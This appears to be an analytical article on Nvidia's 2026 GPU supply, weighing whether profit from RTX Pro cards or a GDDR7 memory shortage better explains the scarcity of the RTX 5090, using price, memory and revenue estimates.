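Nvidia's separation of its gaming and professional lines works poorly when an AI model fits in 32 GB. To generate text, a card has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token (or every batch of tokens, if it serves several users at once). So its speed depends largely on how fast it can read memory. The RTX 5090 reads memory as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 and 28% faster than the RTX PRO 5500. With a small enough model, the RTX 5090 could well be faster than the new PRO 5500.

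Companies that run such models have an obvious reason to buy RTX 5090s, and some of these companies are in countries where American export controls restrict sales. Silva reports that buyers in restricted regions were refitting the cards for AI servers, even though Nvidia offers compliant versions such as the RTX PRO 6000D and the RTX 5090 D V2. Giving the cards a board and cooler that fit a server removes one of the practical differences that Nvidia relies on to separate GeForce from RTX Pro. These buyers also have little reason to worry about the driver licence.

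The compliant gaming cards are a poor substitute, and a buyer willing to break the rules gets a better card by importing an ordinary RTX 5090. Nobody has published a reliable count of refitted cards, so they could make up a large or very small share of RTX 5090 sales.

AI buyers have probably helped to close the price gap between the two lines. A gamer compares an RTX 5090 with other gaming cards and may refuse to pay $6,599, but a company that rents out AI computing compares it with a $16,000 RTX PRO 6000 and may find it good value. As long as both can buy from the same shops, the company can outbid the gamer, and the price of the RTX 5090 moves towards its value for AI.

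Nvidia has a further motive to withhold the RTX 5090. When an AI company pays a reseller $6,599 for one, most of the premium may go to the reseller and the card maker. If the same company bought an RTX PRO 5500 instead, Nvidia would collect most of the money. Plentiful RTX 5090s would also limit what Nvidia could charge for professional cards, because customers with small models could threaten to buy the gaming card.

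At present, the RTX 5090 reduces Nvidia's professional card sales mainly by using the same chips. Nvidia can't make enough RTX PRO 5500s for its existing customers, so if a Chinese company buys a refitted RTX 5090 instead, another customer buys the professional card. The usual argument, that each RTX 5090 in a server replaces the sale of a professional card, was much more plausible in 2025, when resellers were discounting the RTX PRO 6000.

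Nvidia can also sell the RTX PRO 5500 in China, since Reuters describes the card as compliant with the export rules. Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 GB per second, the same as the RTX PRO 6000D's and just below the limit of 1,400 that Washington reportedly applied from April 2025. Nvidia probably chose the narrower memory bus at least partly to stay under that limit. The RTX 5090 D V2 is also below the limit, but it launched at 16,499 yuan, or about $2,300. Nvidia could sell the chip in China for about five times that price by putting it in an RTX PRO 5500 instead.

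Chinese companies are also losing alternatives. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China. Buyers who had counted on those chips have more reason to want RTX PRO 5500s, or RTX 5090s if they can't get the PRO cards.

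However, AI demand does not necessarily make dropping the RTX 5090 more profitable for Nvidia. If companies outside China will pay more than $6,000 for the card, Nvidia could keep making it and raise the price of the kit to capture most of the premium. In the table of Nvidia's possible profits, its gain from moving a chip to a professional card would then fall from $5,250 to as little as $930. In that case, the refused orders in October might have been only a pause, and the RTX 5090 would return at a price few gamers could afford.

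## Whether chips or memory are in short supply

Nvidia makes thousands of dollars more from a GB202 chip in a professional card than from one in an RTX 5090. But profit per chip is the right measure only if chips are in short supply, because a company that is short of one part should favour the product that earns the most per unit of that part. If Nvidia has plenty of chips but too little GDDR7 memory, it should compare profit per gigabyte. The RTX Pro cards look less attractive on that measure because they use so much memory.

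The leakers made claims about how Nvidia divides its chips, but much of the evidence from 2026 concerns memory. Nvidia blamed limited memory supply in January, and in November it reportedly dropped the 24 GB RTX 5080 because GDDR7 had become too expensive.

### What each card earns per gigabyte

If Nvidia had 96 GB of GDDR7 and more GB202 chips than it could use, it could build either three RTX 5090s or one RTX PRO 6000. At launch prices, the professional card would sell for more, at $8,565 compared with $5,997 for the three gaming cards. At mid-November prices, the three gaming cards would sell for more, at about $19,800 compared with $16,000. If Nvidia instead had plenty of memory and only one chip, the professional card would sell for more than a single RTX 5090 at both sets of prices.

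| Card | Memory | Launch price | Per GB | Autumn 2026 price | Per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 | $6,599 | $206 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $8,565 | $89 | $16,000 | $167 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB | – | – | $11,400 (China) | $136 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 48 GB | $4,569 | $95 | – | – |

The RTX PRO 5000 cost the most per gigabyte of memory at launch. Its autumn price is unconfirmed, but it would have to sell for about $9,900 to match the RTX 5090's price per gigabyte at Newegg. If its price has risen by 87%, as the RTX PRO 6000's has, it now costs $178 per gigabyte, less than the RTX 5090 but more than the other two professional cards.

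The RTX 5090's lead in revenue per gigabyte depends on the shop price. The cheapest RTX 5090 at Best Buy on the day of the leak brought in $251 per gigabyte, but the one Walmart sold in September brought in $134, less than the RTX PRO 6000 or the Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500.

More importantly, card makers and shops may keep most of the premium on an RTX 5090, so street prices don't measure Nvidia's revenue. The relevant figure is Nvidia's own profit per gigabyte, which depends on the price of the kit and of the memory modules in it. In July, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed prices of roughly $20 for a 2 GB module and $60 to $70 for a 3 GB one, which unnamed sources had given to the hardware site VideoCardz. Both are well below the $40 and $100 that the earlier profit estimates assumed for autumn.

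The next table uses $20 and $65. As before, it assumes $300 for the chip, $360 for the board and cooler, and 15% of the professional cards' prices for the companies in between. The RTX 5090 appears twice because Nvidia's current kit price is unknown. The lower price adds a single $300 increase to the estimated launch price of $1,440. TweakTown's *NVIDIA is reportedly preparing an RTX 5090 price hike* relayed that increase from Board Channels. The higher price is the most MSI could have paid without someone losing money on the Walmart sale.

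| Card | Nvidia's profit per chip (est.) | Nvidia's profit per GB (est.) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, kit at $1,740 | $1,120 | $35 |
| RTX 5090, kit at $3,940 | $3,320 | $104 |
| RTX PRO 5500, Chinese orders | $7,210 | $86 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $10,860 | $113 |

On these estimates, the RTX PRO 5500 earns Nvidia more per gigabyte than the RTX 5090 unless the RTX 5090 kit costs more than about $3,370, or 2.3 times its estimated launch price. Nvidia may have raised the kit price that far, since some reports of increases in 2026 give no figures. But although the ranking reverses at street prices, this is not good evidence that a company short of memory would prefer to build RTX 5090s. A memory shortage mainly weakens the motive for a shift. At the higher kit price, the RTX PRO 5500 earns more than twice as much per chip but 17% less per gigabyte.

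The calculation also treats all GDDR7 as interchangeable, which is true only over several months. The RTX 5090 uses 2 GB modules, while the RTX PRO 5500 and 6000 use 3 GB modules. Memory makers can change how many of each they produce, but Nvidia can't build an 84 GB card from modules it has already bought for the RTX 5090, because 28 of them would give only 56 GB. If only the 3 GB modules ran short, Nvidia would have a reason to keep building RTX 5090s with the leftover GB202 chips.

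### Why GDDR7 is scarce

GDDR7 is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer and phone. Like DDR5 for PCs and servers, LPDDR for phones and HBM for data-centre AI chips, it stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. These types differ mainly in how they move data in and out, so a memory maker can give its production lines to whichever earns the most. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that their output was growing but had not caught up with demand.

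As recently as mid-2025, the three companies were gradually moving capacity to GDDR7 for Nvidia's new graphics cards, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*. But HBM and DDR5, which compete with GDDR7 for the same factories and go into AI servers, soon became more profitable. That October, TrendForce (2025) noted that HBM3e, a recent version of HBM, competed with DDR5 for the same production capacity. HBM3e had sold for more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, but TrendForce expected DDR5 to become the more profitable of the two from early 2026.

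*Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reported in June that the shortage had spread from HBM and other premium products to virtually every kind of memory. In October, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) summarised a TrendForce survey which found that GDDR7 output was limited because memory makers were giving their most advanced production lines to server memory.

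Large memory buyers usually pay contract prices, which they negotiate each quarter. TrendForce forecasts these for conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM.

| Quarter | Forecast change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | Up to +63% |
| Q3 2026 | +13 to 18% |
| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15% |
| Q1 2027 | +5 to 10% |
| Q2 2027 | +3 to 8% |
| Q3 2027 | 0 to +5% |
| Q4 2027 | 0 to +5% |

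The second-quarter forecast comes from TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, the third-quarter one from DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and those for 2027 from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If the second-quarter rise reached 63%, prices at least doubled between March and December. Under the 2027 forecasts, prices would rise more slowly but still end that year 8 to 31% higher. SK Hynix is more pessimistic, according to Morales, and expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage, with no relief until 2030.

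These figures cover all conventional DRAM, of which GDDR7 is a small part. DRAMeXchange found that graphics memory prices were rising too, but Nvidia's kit prices are an unreliable guide to how much. Suppliers and card makers told the press of several increases during the year. TweakTown's *NVIDIA increases GeForce RTX GPU pricing for its partners* (2026) covered one in January that applied to all chips Nvidia sold with GDDR6 or GDDR7, and TweakTown covered another in August. The $300 increase on the RTX 5090, reported in May, was supposedly due to memory costs. Spread over 16 modules, it comes to almost $19 each, close to the $20 that VideoCardz's sources gave two months later as the price of a 2 GB module. Memory prices can't have risen that much unless the modules had cost almost nothing before, so Nvidia probably kept some of the increase. The RTX 5090 D V2 reportedly went up by the same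 $300, although it has a quarter less memory.

### How AI data centres use up the supply

In *Memory Prices Soar*, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026)

The firm estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and a further 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash storage would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, these companies' spending on memory would more than double in 2027, and their spending on everything else would fall slightly.

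DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, at nearly $200 billion, but shipments had grown by only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers therefore paid about four and a half times as much for the same amount of memory.

The largest customers have also reserved much of the future memory supply. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reported in October that AI and cloud companies were signing agreements of three to five years. IDC, another research firm, estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of capacity. The 70% figure may describe the most heavily committed maker rather than the average.

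Other buyers compete for the remaining memory. The hardware site Gamers Nexus tracked retail prices for *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) and found that 32 GB DDR5 kits cost 363% more than a year earlier. It also quoted an IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by 16.7% in 2026 and the average price would rise by 27.6%. IDC's December forecast, which Android Authority covered in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), is for phone and PC shipments each to fall by about 14% and phone prices to rise by about 29%. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027.

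Makers of cheap graphics cards can partly avoid the memory shortage by using older memory, but GB202 cards can't use it. According to 蘇, some PC brands were considering a return to GDDR6 to cut costs, although memory makers were phasing it out.

### The supply of 3 GB modules

All three memory makers now offer 3 GB modules. Micron had joined Samsung and SK Hynix by February (NewMaxx, 2026, *Micron joins the 3GB GDDR7 party, introduces 36 Gbps modules for GPUs*). But at July prices, the 3 GB modules cost at least twice as much per gigabyte as the 2 GB ones, which suggests that they were in especially short supply.

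Memory prices were already holding up gaming cards. Morales reports that a source told VideoCardz one card maker had received chips for the planned RTX 50 Super cards, but Nvidia had put the launch on hold because of the price of 3 GB memory modules. The Super cards use smaller chips than GB202, but TSMC makes them on the same 4N process. If the account is accurate, finished Nvidia chips were waiting for memory in July, as one would expect if memory was the scarcer part.

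GDDR7 was scarce at first because its makers had moved production elsewhere, not because of demand from professional cards. In early July, DRAMeXchange wrote that the RTX PRO 6000 had not produced the expected surge in GDDR7 orders and that weak laptop sales had reduced demand further. By October, 蘇 was reporting that AI chips were driving demand for GDDR7. Nvidia had introduced the RTX PRO 5500 between the two reports, so the change fits a move towards professional cards, though "AI chips" could include other companies' products.

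Three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, Nvidia's maximum for 2027 according to Reuters, would need 84 million 3 GB GDDR7 modules, as much memory as 7.9 million RTX 5090s. At $65 each, the modules would cost about $5.5 billion, less than 1% of a year's DRAM revenue at the third-quarter rate. Memory makers could probably produce that many if Nvidia paid enough and ordered early enough, but they could not do so within a few weeks.

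### Whether GB202 competes with data-centre chips

The evidence that chips are scarce is weaker. Fortune reported that TSMC still could not meet demand for Nvidia's products, but the report was about AI accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Whether that shortage affects GB202 depends on which stage of production is limiting the supply of accelerators.

GB202 competes with Nvidia's data-centre accelerators for factory time at the first stage of production, when TSMC makes the wafers. GB202 and the older H100 and H200 accelerators use TSMC's 4N process, while the Blackwell B200 and B300 use 4NP, a refinement of 4N. Both processes belong to TSMC's 5 nm family and can share most of the same equipment.

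Nvidia might compare the B300 with GB202 cards by sales per wafer. A B300 contains two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 mm² each. About 65 of these fit on a wafer, so if 80% are usable, a wafer supplies 26 accelerators. At an assumed $35,000 each, they would sell for $910,000, part of which pays for their memory and packaging. If 80% of the chips on a GB202 wafer are also usable, it supplies 56 cards, which would sell for about $640,000 as RTX PRO 5500s in China. The same chips would bring in about $220,000 if sold with memory as RTX 5090 kits at $3,940 each.

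A severe wafer shortage would therefore give Nvidia a reason to make fewer GB202 chips overall, including those for RTX Pro cards. Yet Nvidia introduced the RTX PRO 5500 in September and plans to make as many as three million of the cards in 2027. At 56 usable chips per wafer, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but outside estimates for the 5 nm family generally exceed 100,000 wafers a month.

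Demand for these lines should also ease, because Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of data-centre chips, uses a newer 3 nm process. If the AI chips that Nvidia stopped shipping to China in November were mainly H200s, it may also need fewer 4N wafers for H200s. A chip takes roughly three months or more to make, so any extra GB202 chips from the freed wafers would arrive in 2027.

At the later stages, GB202 barely competes with the accelerators. A B300 uses eight stacks of HBM, each made of several layers of memory connected by vertical wires. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, for a total of 8,192. An ordinary circuit board can't hold so many fine wires, so TSMC mounts the processor and the stacks side by side on a shared base with much denser wiring. This advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS, needs its own production lines, and their capacity has often limited the supply of AI accelerators.

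GB202 has only 512 data lines, so it can go in a conventional package, which the card maker solders to an ordinary circuit board along with the GDDR7 modules. A shortage of HBM or CoWoS capacity would therefore not hold up GB202 directly. It could even increase the supply of GB202, because Nvidia could make graphics chips from wafers it can't turn into finished accelerators. That makes the RTX Pro line an attractive way to sell more AI hardware. HBM affects GB202 mainly indirectly, because memory makers that devote more production lines to HBM have less capacity for GDDR7.

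TechRadar nevertheless calls the silicon the scarce part, and argues that 52 GB of extra memory falls far short of explaining the price of an RTX PRO 5500. It is right about the memory, which at July prices costs about $1,500 more than an RTX 5090's, while the Chinese orders are priced $4,800 above the Newegg card. But that gap reflects how much AI companies will pay for the card and doesn't show which part is scarce. The failed plan for a Noctua RTX 5090 is more direct evidence of a GB202 shortage, but it concerns one small order.

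### Whether the memory shortage explains the refused orders

The memory shortage is much better documented than any shortage of chips, and it probably explains why Nvidia is making fewer gaming cards overall. But it doesn't explain well why der8auer's card maker could not order RTX 5090 kits.

The price of memory can't be the reason for the shift. At July prices, the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory cost about $320, less than 5% of what the card sold for in November. Even at five times that price, Nvidia and the card maker could still make money. The 24 GB RTX 5080 was much more vulnerable to memory prices, because its eight 3 GB modules would have cost about $520 on a card meant to replace one with a list price of about $1,000.

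A shortage of reasonably priced 2 GB memory modules probably does not explain the shift by itself. If modules were the only constraint, Nvidia should have taken them from the RTX 5070 Ti, which uses the same size and was still on sale in late November. Sixteen modules are enough for one RTX 5090 or two RTX 5070 Tis. One RTX 5090 sold for $6,599, compared with about $2,400 for two RTX 5070 Tis, and its list price is also higher, at $1,999 against $1,498 for the pair. The RTX 5070 Tis in shops may have come from older deliveries, but the Board Channels report of a 20 to 30% cut in gaming chips implies that most GeForce production was continuing.

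Nvidia's refusal to sell RTX 5090 kits therefore makes more sense if it wanted the GB202 chips for something else. This supports the claim of a deliberate shift, provided that Nvidia did more than briefly pause sales and that it refused other card makers too.

The memory shortage may still determine how long such a shift lasts. If a lack of 3 GB modules limits the first deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500, Nvidia could be storing GB202 chips until the modules arrive. On the estimates above, Nvidia would earn at least $3,900 more per chip from an RTX PRO 5500 than from an RTX 5090, so waiting a few months would be worthwhile. Waiting a year or more would be riskier, because newer products could reduce demand for the card and the US government could change the export rules. If 3 GB modules stay scarce through 2027, Nvidia may have more GB202 chips than it can put into professional cards, and the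 RTX 5090 would be the obvious use for the rest.

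## How the shift fits Nvidia's supply priorities in 2026

If Nvidia held GB202 chips back from gamers because professional cards earn more, it probably treated its other gaming products similarly. Its accounts and product decisions in 2026 mostly fit that explanation. But Nvidia was also short of parts for its largest customers, and in May it stopped publishing the gaming and professional figures that would have shown a shift most clearly.

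### Revenue by product line

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 (the third quarter of its fiscal 2027), about twice as much as a year earlier.

| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Data centre | Everything else | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | $51.2bn | $5.8bn | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $62.3bn | $5.8bn | 75% |
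| April 2026 | $81.6bn | $75.2bn | $6.4bn | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $89.0bn | $7.2bn | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | $107.6bn | $8.2bn | 74.8% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. The split between data centre and everything else in the first two rows is derived from growth rates that Nvidia published later.

Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 110% over the year and its other revenue by 42%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing. Data centre revenue rose by $56.4 billion, and other revenue rose by $2.4 billion. The data centre accounted for about 93% of sales, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026). Vera Rubin, a data-centre system that Nvidia began shipping only in August, brought in $20 billion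 (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026), more than twice Nvidia's revenue from outside the data centre.

Nvidia last reported separate full-year figures for gaming and professional graphics for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. Gaming brought in $16.0 billion, up 41%, and professional graphics $3.2 billion, up 70%. Together they made up about 9% of the year's $215.9 billion revenue, and gaming alone made up 7.4%. Tom's Hardware calculated a graphics share of 11.45%, but the $22.2 billion it used is 10.3% of the total and seems to include chips for cars.

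At the end of that year, gaming revenue fell from about $4.3 billion in the October quarter to $3.7 billion in the January quarter, a drop that Tom's Hardware considered normal for the season. Professional graphics revenue rose from the $760 million Nvidia reported for the October quarter to about $1.3 billion. Part of that increase probably came from the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer that Nvidia had just begun to ship and counted as professional graphics.

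### The figures Nvidia no longer publishes

On 20 May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, announced that the company would report only two categories from then on, Data Center and Edge Computing. According to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Edge Computing includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. GeForce cards and workstation RTX Pro cards are therefore now counted in the same total. If Nvidia moves a GB202 chip from an RTX 5090 to an RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, the only change in its accounts will be a slightly higher Edge Computing figure. RTX Pro cards for servers probably count as data centre revenue.

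When an analyst on the same call asked what had prompted the change, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said Nvidia wanted investors to understand its business better and described the variety of its AI customers. This reason is believable, since gaming made up only 5.5% of revenue in the last quarter for which Nvidia reported it, and many companies would not list such a small line separately. But the change left outsiders without the most useful figures about five months before the leak.

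The combined total still allows a rough estimate. Cars and a few smaller products brought in about $0.8 billion in the January quarter. If they had grown to $1 billion by October and gaming was still at $3.7 billion, professional graphics and any new products brought in about $3.5 billion, 4.6 times as much as professional graphics a year earlier. Even if gaming had grown to $5 billion, which is unlikely given what Nvidia said about consumer demand, the remaining $2.2 billion would be almost three times the year-earlier revenue from professional graphics.

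This increase in revenue overstates the increase in the number of cards sold. The price of the RTX PRO 6000 rose 87% between its launch and the autumn. If prices across the professional line had risen as much, that alone would have raised its quarterly revenue from $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion. The October quarter probably also includes Nvidia's first sales of RTX Spark processors to PC makers. Professional graphics clearly grew, but the accounts don't show how many more GB202 chips it used.

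The next results, due in early 2027, are unlikely to settle the matter. The October quarter ended only 15 days after the leak, so the January quarter will be the first to show the full effect of any shift, but that effect will appear only within the Edge Computing total. Nvidia could also be storing the chips without outsiders noticing, because 200,000 GB202 chips at about $300 each would add only $60 million to an inventory that Nvidia (2026) reported as $31.6 billion in July.

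### What the finance chief said about gaming

Kress gave her clearest warning on 25 February 2026, when Nvidia reported its January quarter. She told analysts that a memory shortage would hold back the gaming business in the following quarter and beyond, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Asked whether gaming revenue could still grow that year, she said Nvidia would love to have more supply but that she expected it to be tight for a couple of quarters.

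TechSpot took the warning as near-confirmation that the RTX 50 Super cards would not arrive soon, if ever. That was a reasonable guess, but Kress had spoken only about supply.

On the May call, she said that consumer demand had fallen "modestly due to higher memory and system prices", while strong demand for Blackwell workstations had contributed to growth. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage raises prices and higher prices put buyers off. But while weak demand could explain lower sales of mainstream cards, it hardly explains a shortage of the RTX 5090, which was selling for several times its list price.

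Kress did not discuss gaming in her prepared remarks for Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August. Andreadis (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* that the results did not indicate how gaming revenue was developing. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, attributed that quarter's growth in Edge Computing to workstations and reported that memory prices had held back consumer PCs.

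The couple of quarters that Kress mentioned in February would have ended by about August. Supply was still constrained in October, according to Fisher. The reported cut in gaming chips was to run until January 2027. Either Kress's forecast was too optimistic or Nvidia gave the parts that became available to other products.

### Cuts, delays and a launch

Nvidia announced very little about its consumer graphics plans in 2026. Most of what outsiders believe about them comes from unnamed sources.

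| Date | Decision | Status | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Lower output of RTX 50 cards | Reported by The Information | Kress warned of tight supply the same month |
| February | RTX 50 Super cards postponed | Reported | None on sale by late November |
| February | Next GeForce generation delayed | Reported | Too early to check |
| May to July | RTX Spark processor for Windows PCs | Announced | First PCs on sale in October |
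| October | No more GB202 chips for GeForce | Reported | Nvidia denied discontinuing the RTX 5090 |
| November | Gaming chips cut by 20 to 30% | Reported | Runs until January 2027 |

The Information, a technology news site, blamed the memory shortage for the cuts and delays it reported in February. Kress's warning later that month supports the report of lower output, since a company that expects tight supply will usually make fewer cards. It gives much less support to the reported delay of the next generation. Nvidia had not announced a date for those cards, so nobody outside the company can measure a delay.

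The delay of the Super cards is the best supported of the reported delays. Nvidia never announced the cards, but in July their release was reportedly held up only by the lack of affordable 3 GB memory modules. Two months later, Nvidia introduced the RTX PRO 5500, a professional product that needs far more of these modules. This case is the closest parallel to the reported GB202 shift, although it also depends on unnamed sources.

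RTX Spark is the main evidence that Nvidia had not lost interest in consumers. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft for Windows PCs and describes it as a "superchip" capable of a petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations per second. Its rated speed matches the DGX Spark's, which uses LPDDR memory. If RTX Spark also uses LPDDR, it needs neither GB202 chips nor GDDR7 modules, though it would still compete with GeForce indirectly for the memory makers' production lines.

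The launch of RTX Spark counts against the broad claim that Nvidia puts consumers last, but it is little evidence of how Nvidia prioritizes GeForce cards. Nvidia promotes RTX Spark largely for running AI programs on a PC. Nvidia also supplies the PC's main processor, so it can earn money from a part that Intel or AMD would otherwise have sold.

### Shortage or choice

The scarcity of RTX 5090s has two common explanations. One is that Nvidia ranks its products by profit and puts GeForce at the bottom. The other is that Nvidia supplies every line as far as parts allow, and shortages affect the RTX 5090 most because it needs more memory than any other gaming card.

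The parts shortage is real, not invented to mislead gamers, because it also limits Nvidia's sales to its best customers, those buying for data centres. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. If fiscal 2027 revenue comes to about $424 billion, as Nvidia's latest forecast implies, the difference is roughly $127 billion of sales. Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November, according to Shilov, so the gap may have narrowed.

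But a shortage alone does not determine which customers go without. Data centre revenue more than doubled in a year when memory was scarce, while gaming revenue probably changed little or fell. Kress also told analysts that memory scarcity was "driven in large part by the AI buildout itself". Nvidia is the largest supplier to that buildout, so its data-centre orders helped create the shortage that limits its gaming cards.

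Nvidia's purchasing contracts suggest the same priorities. Its supply commitments, or promised future purchases from suppliers, rose from $279 billion in August to $390 billion in November. In May it had reported $145 billion on a broader measure that also included inventory and prepayments. Memory accounted for $160 billion of the August commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. At July prices, the memory modules for a million RTX 5090s would have cost about $320 million, or 0.2% of that $160 billion.

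Nvidia could have afforded the memory for its top gaming card, but it may not have been able to get it, since memory makers decide how much GDDR7 to produce and could earn more from other products. Still, Nvidia's promise to spend $160 billion on memory gives it considerable influence over what its suppliers make, and a million RTX 5090s would need very little of their output.

The memory explanation also does not easily account for the order in which gaming cards became scarce. If Nvidia wanted the most revenue from limited memory, it would prioritize the cards with the highest price per gigabyte.

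| Card | Memory | List price | Per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $62 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $47 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $46 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $37 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $27 |

By this measure, the RTX 5090 should be among the last GeForce cards to face supply cuts, and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti among the first. Card makers described a similar pattern in January, when the RTX 5070 Ti and cheaper models were reportedly at risk and the RTX 5090 was not. Memory was already scarce then, and the main change by October was that Nvidia had a professional card that could use the RTX 5090's grade of chip.

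Nvidia might instead have tried to supply as many gamers as possible. An RTX 5090 uses 16 memory modules, enough for four RTX 5060s, so making one fewer RTX 5090 would let Nvidia supply four buyers instead of one. This is the most convincing version of the memory explanation, and it leads to different predictions from the profit explanation.

| | If Nvidia ranks by profit | If memory decides | Evidence from 2026 |
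|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper GeForce cards | Scarcer as well | Fairly plentiful | Reported cuts, but most production apparently continued |
| RTX Pro cards | Available to those who pay | Scarcer than the RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 on sale at $16,000, RTX PRO 5500 heavily over-ordered |
| Professional revenue | Rises | Flat or falling | Rose strongly |

Nvidia does not publish unit shipments, so its supply has to be estimated from revenue, prices and trade reports. The reported cut of 20 to 30% to cheaper GeForce cards is too large to suggest that dropping the RTX 5090 freed memory for them, but too small to suggest that Nvidia has abandoned gamers. Weak demand could also explain the cut, because Nvidia would have reason to make fewer mainstream cards in a shrinking PC market even if it had plenty of memory.

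The RTX Pro cards more clearly suggest that memory alone did not decide which GB202 cards stayed available. An RTX PRO 6000 needs three times as much memory as an RTX 5090, so it should have disappeared first if memory were the only constraint. Nvidia still offered it on its own marketplace in November, workstation sales had driven growth for at least two quarters, and Nvidia had added another professional card with 84 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 stayed in stock partly because its high price means fewer people can afford it. But according to der8auer's card maker, Nvidia took no orders for RTX 5090 kits, though it could have raised their price too and kept selling them.

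The enormous backlog for the RTX PRO 5500 shows that professional cards are also in short supply, but it does not support the memory explanation. Nvidia created that backlog by offering a new card with a very large memory when it could not supply its existing ones.

Profit therefore explains the GB202 shift better than the memory shortage does, though the shortage explains much of what happened to the rest of the GeForce range. The October leak did not involve the RTX 5080's chip, even though Nvidia also sells that chip in cheaper professional cards, so it would be an overstatement to say that GeForce comes last. Nvidia seems to favour professional cards when their buyers will take nearly every chip at a much higher price, and to keep supplying gamers otherwise.

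The comparison of profit margins is less clear because it depends on the price of an RTX 5090 kit. Nvidia does not publish margins by product, but on the earlier cost estimates it keeps 64% of the price of a $1,740 kit and about 74% of what it receives for an RTX PRO 5500 in China. At a kit price of $3,940, the RTX 5090 would have the higher margin but still earn less profit per chip.

Nvidia had a particular reason to care about margins that autumn. Kress warned in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and that gross margin would fall to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter. Nvidia kept that range in its November forecast, which is reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. On expected revenue of $130 billion, a fall from 74.8% to the midpoint of that range would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion.

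### GB202 beside the data centre

GB202 cards bring in very little compared with Nvidia's data-centre products. If, for illustration, they accounted for half of the estimated $3.5 billion from professional graphics and new products and a fifth of $3.7 billion in gaming revenue, they would have brought in about $2.5 billion in the October quarter, or 2.3% as much as the data-centre business. Even if all Edge Computing revenue came from GB202, it would be only 7.6% as much. These estimates leave out RTX Pro cards for servers, which probably appear in the data-centre total.

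On the same assumptions, the RTX 5090 and its Chinese versions bring in about $740 million a quarter, or 0.6% of Nvidia's revenue. Moving 100,000 chips from RTX 5090s to RTX PRO 5500s would earn Nvidia an extra $390 million to $610 million, less than 1% of its operating profit for the October quarter. One could argue that Nvidia has no need to upset gamers over such small amounts.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the small size of the business also means that Nvidia would lose little by disappointing RTX 5090 buyers, most of whom have no equally fast card to switch to. The managers of its graphics products are also presumably judged on graphics sales, so an extra half a billion dollars, about 6% of a quarter's Edge Computing revenue, would be a substantial gain for them.

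Potential sales in 2027 are also far larger than those in 2026. If Nvidia made three million RTX PRO 5500s, the most it could supply according to Reuters' sources, and received 85% of the Chinese price for each, it would earn about $29 billion in revenue. That is 1.8 times its gaming revenue in fiscal 2026, a record year, and about 4% of the total revenue it forecast in August for fiscal 2028. The extra profit, compared with selling the same chips in RTX 5090 kits, would be $12 billion to $18 billion. This estimate holds the RTX 5090's price constant, although gamers would buy three million more only if the price fell.

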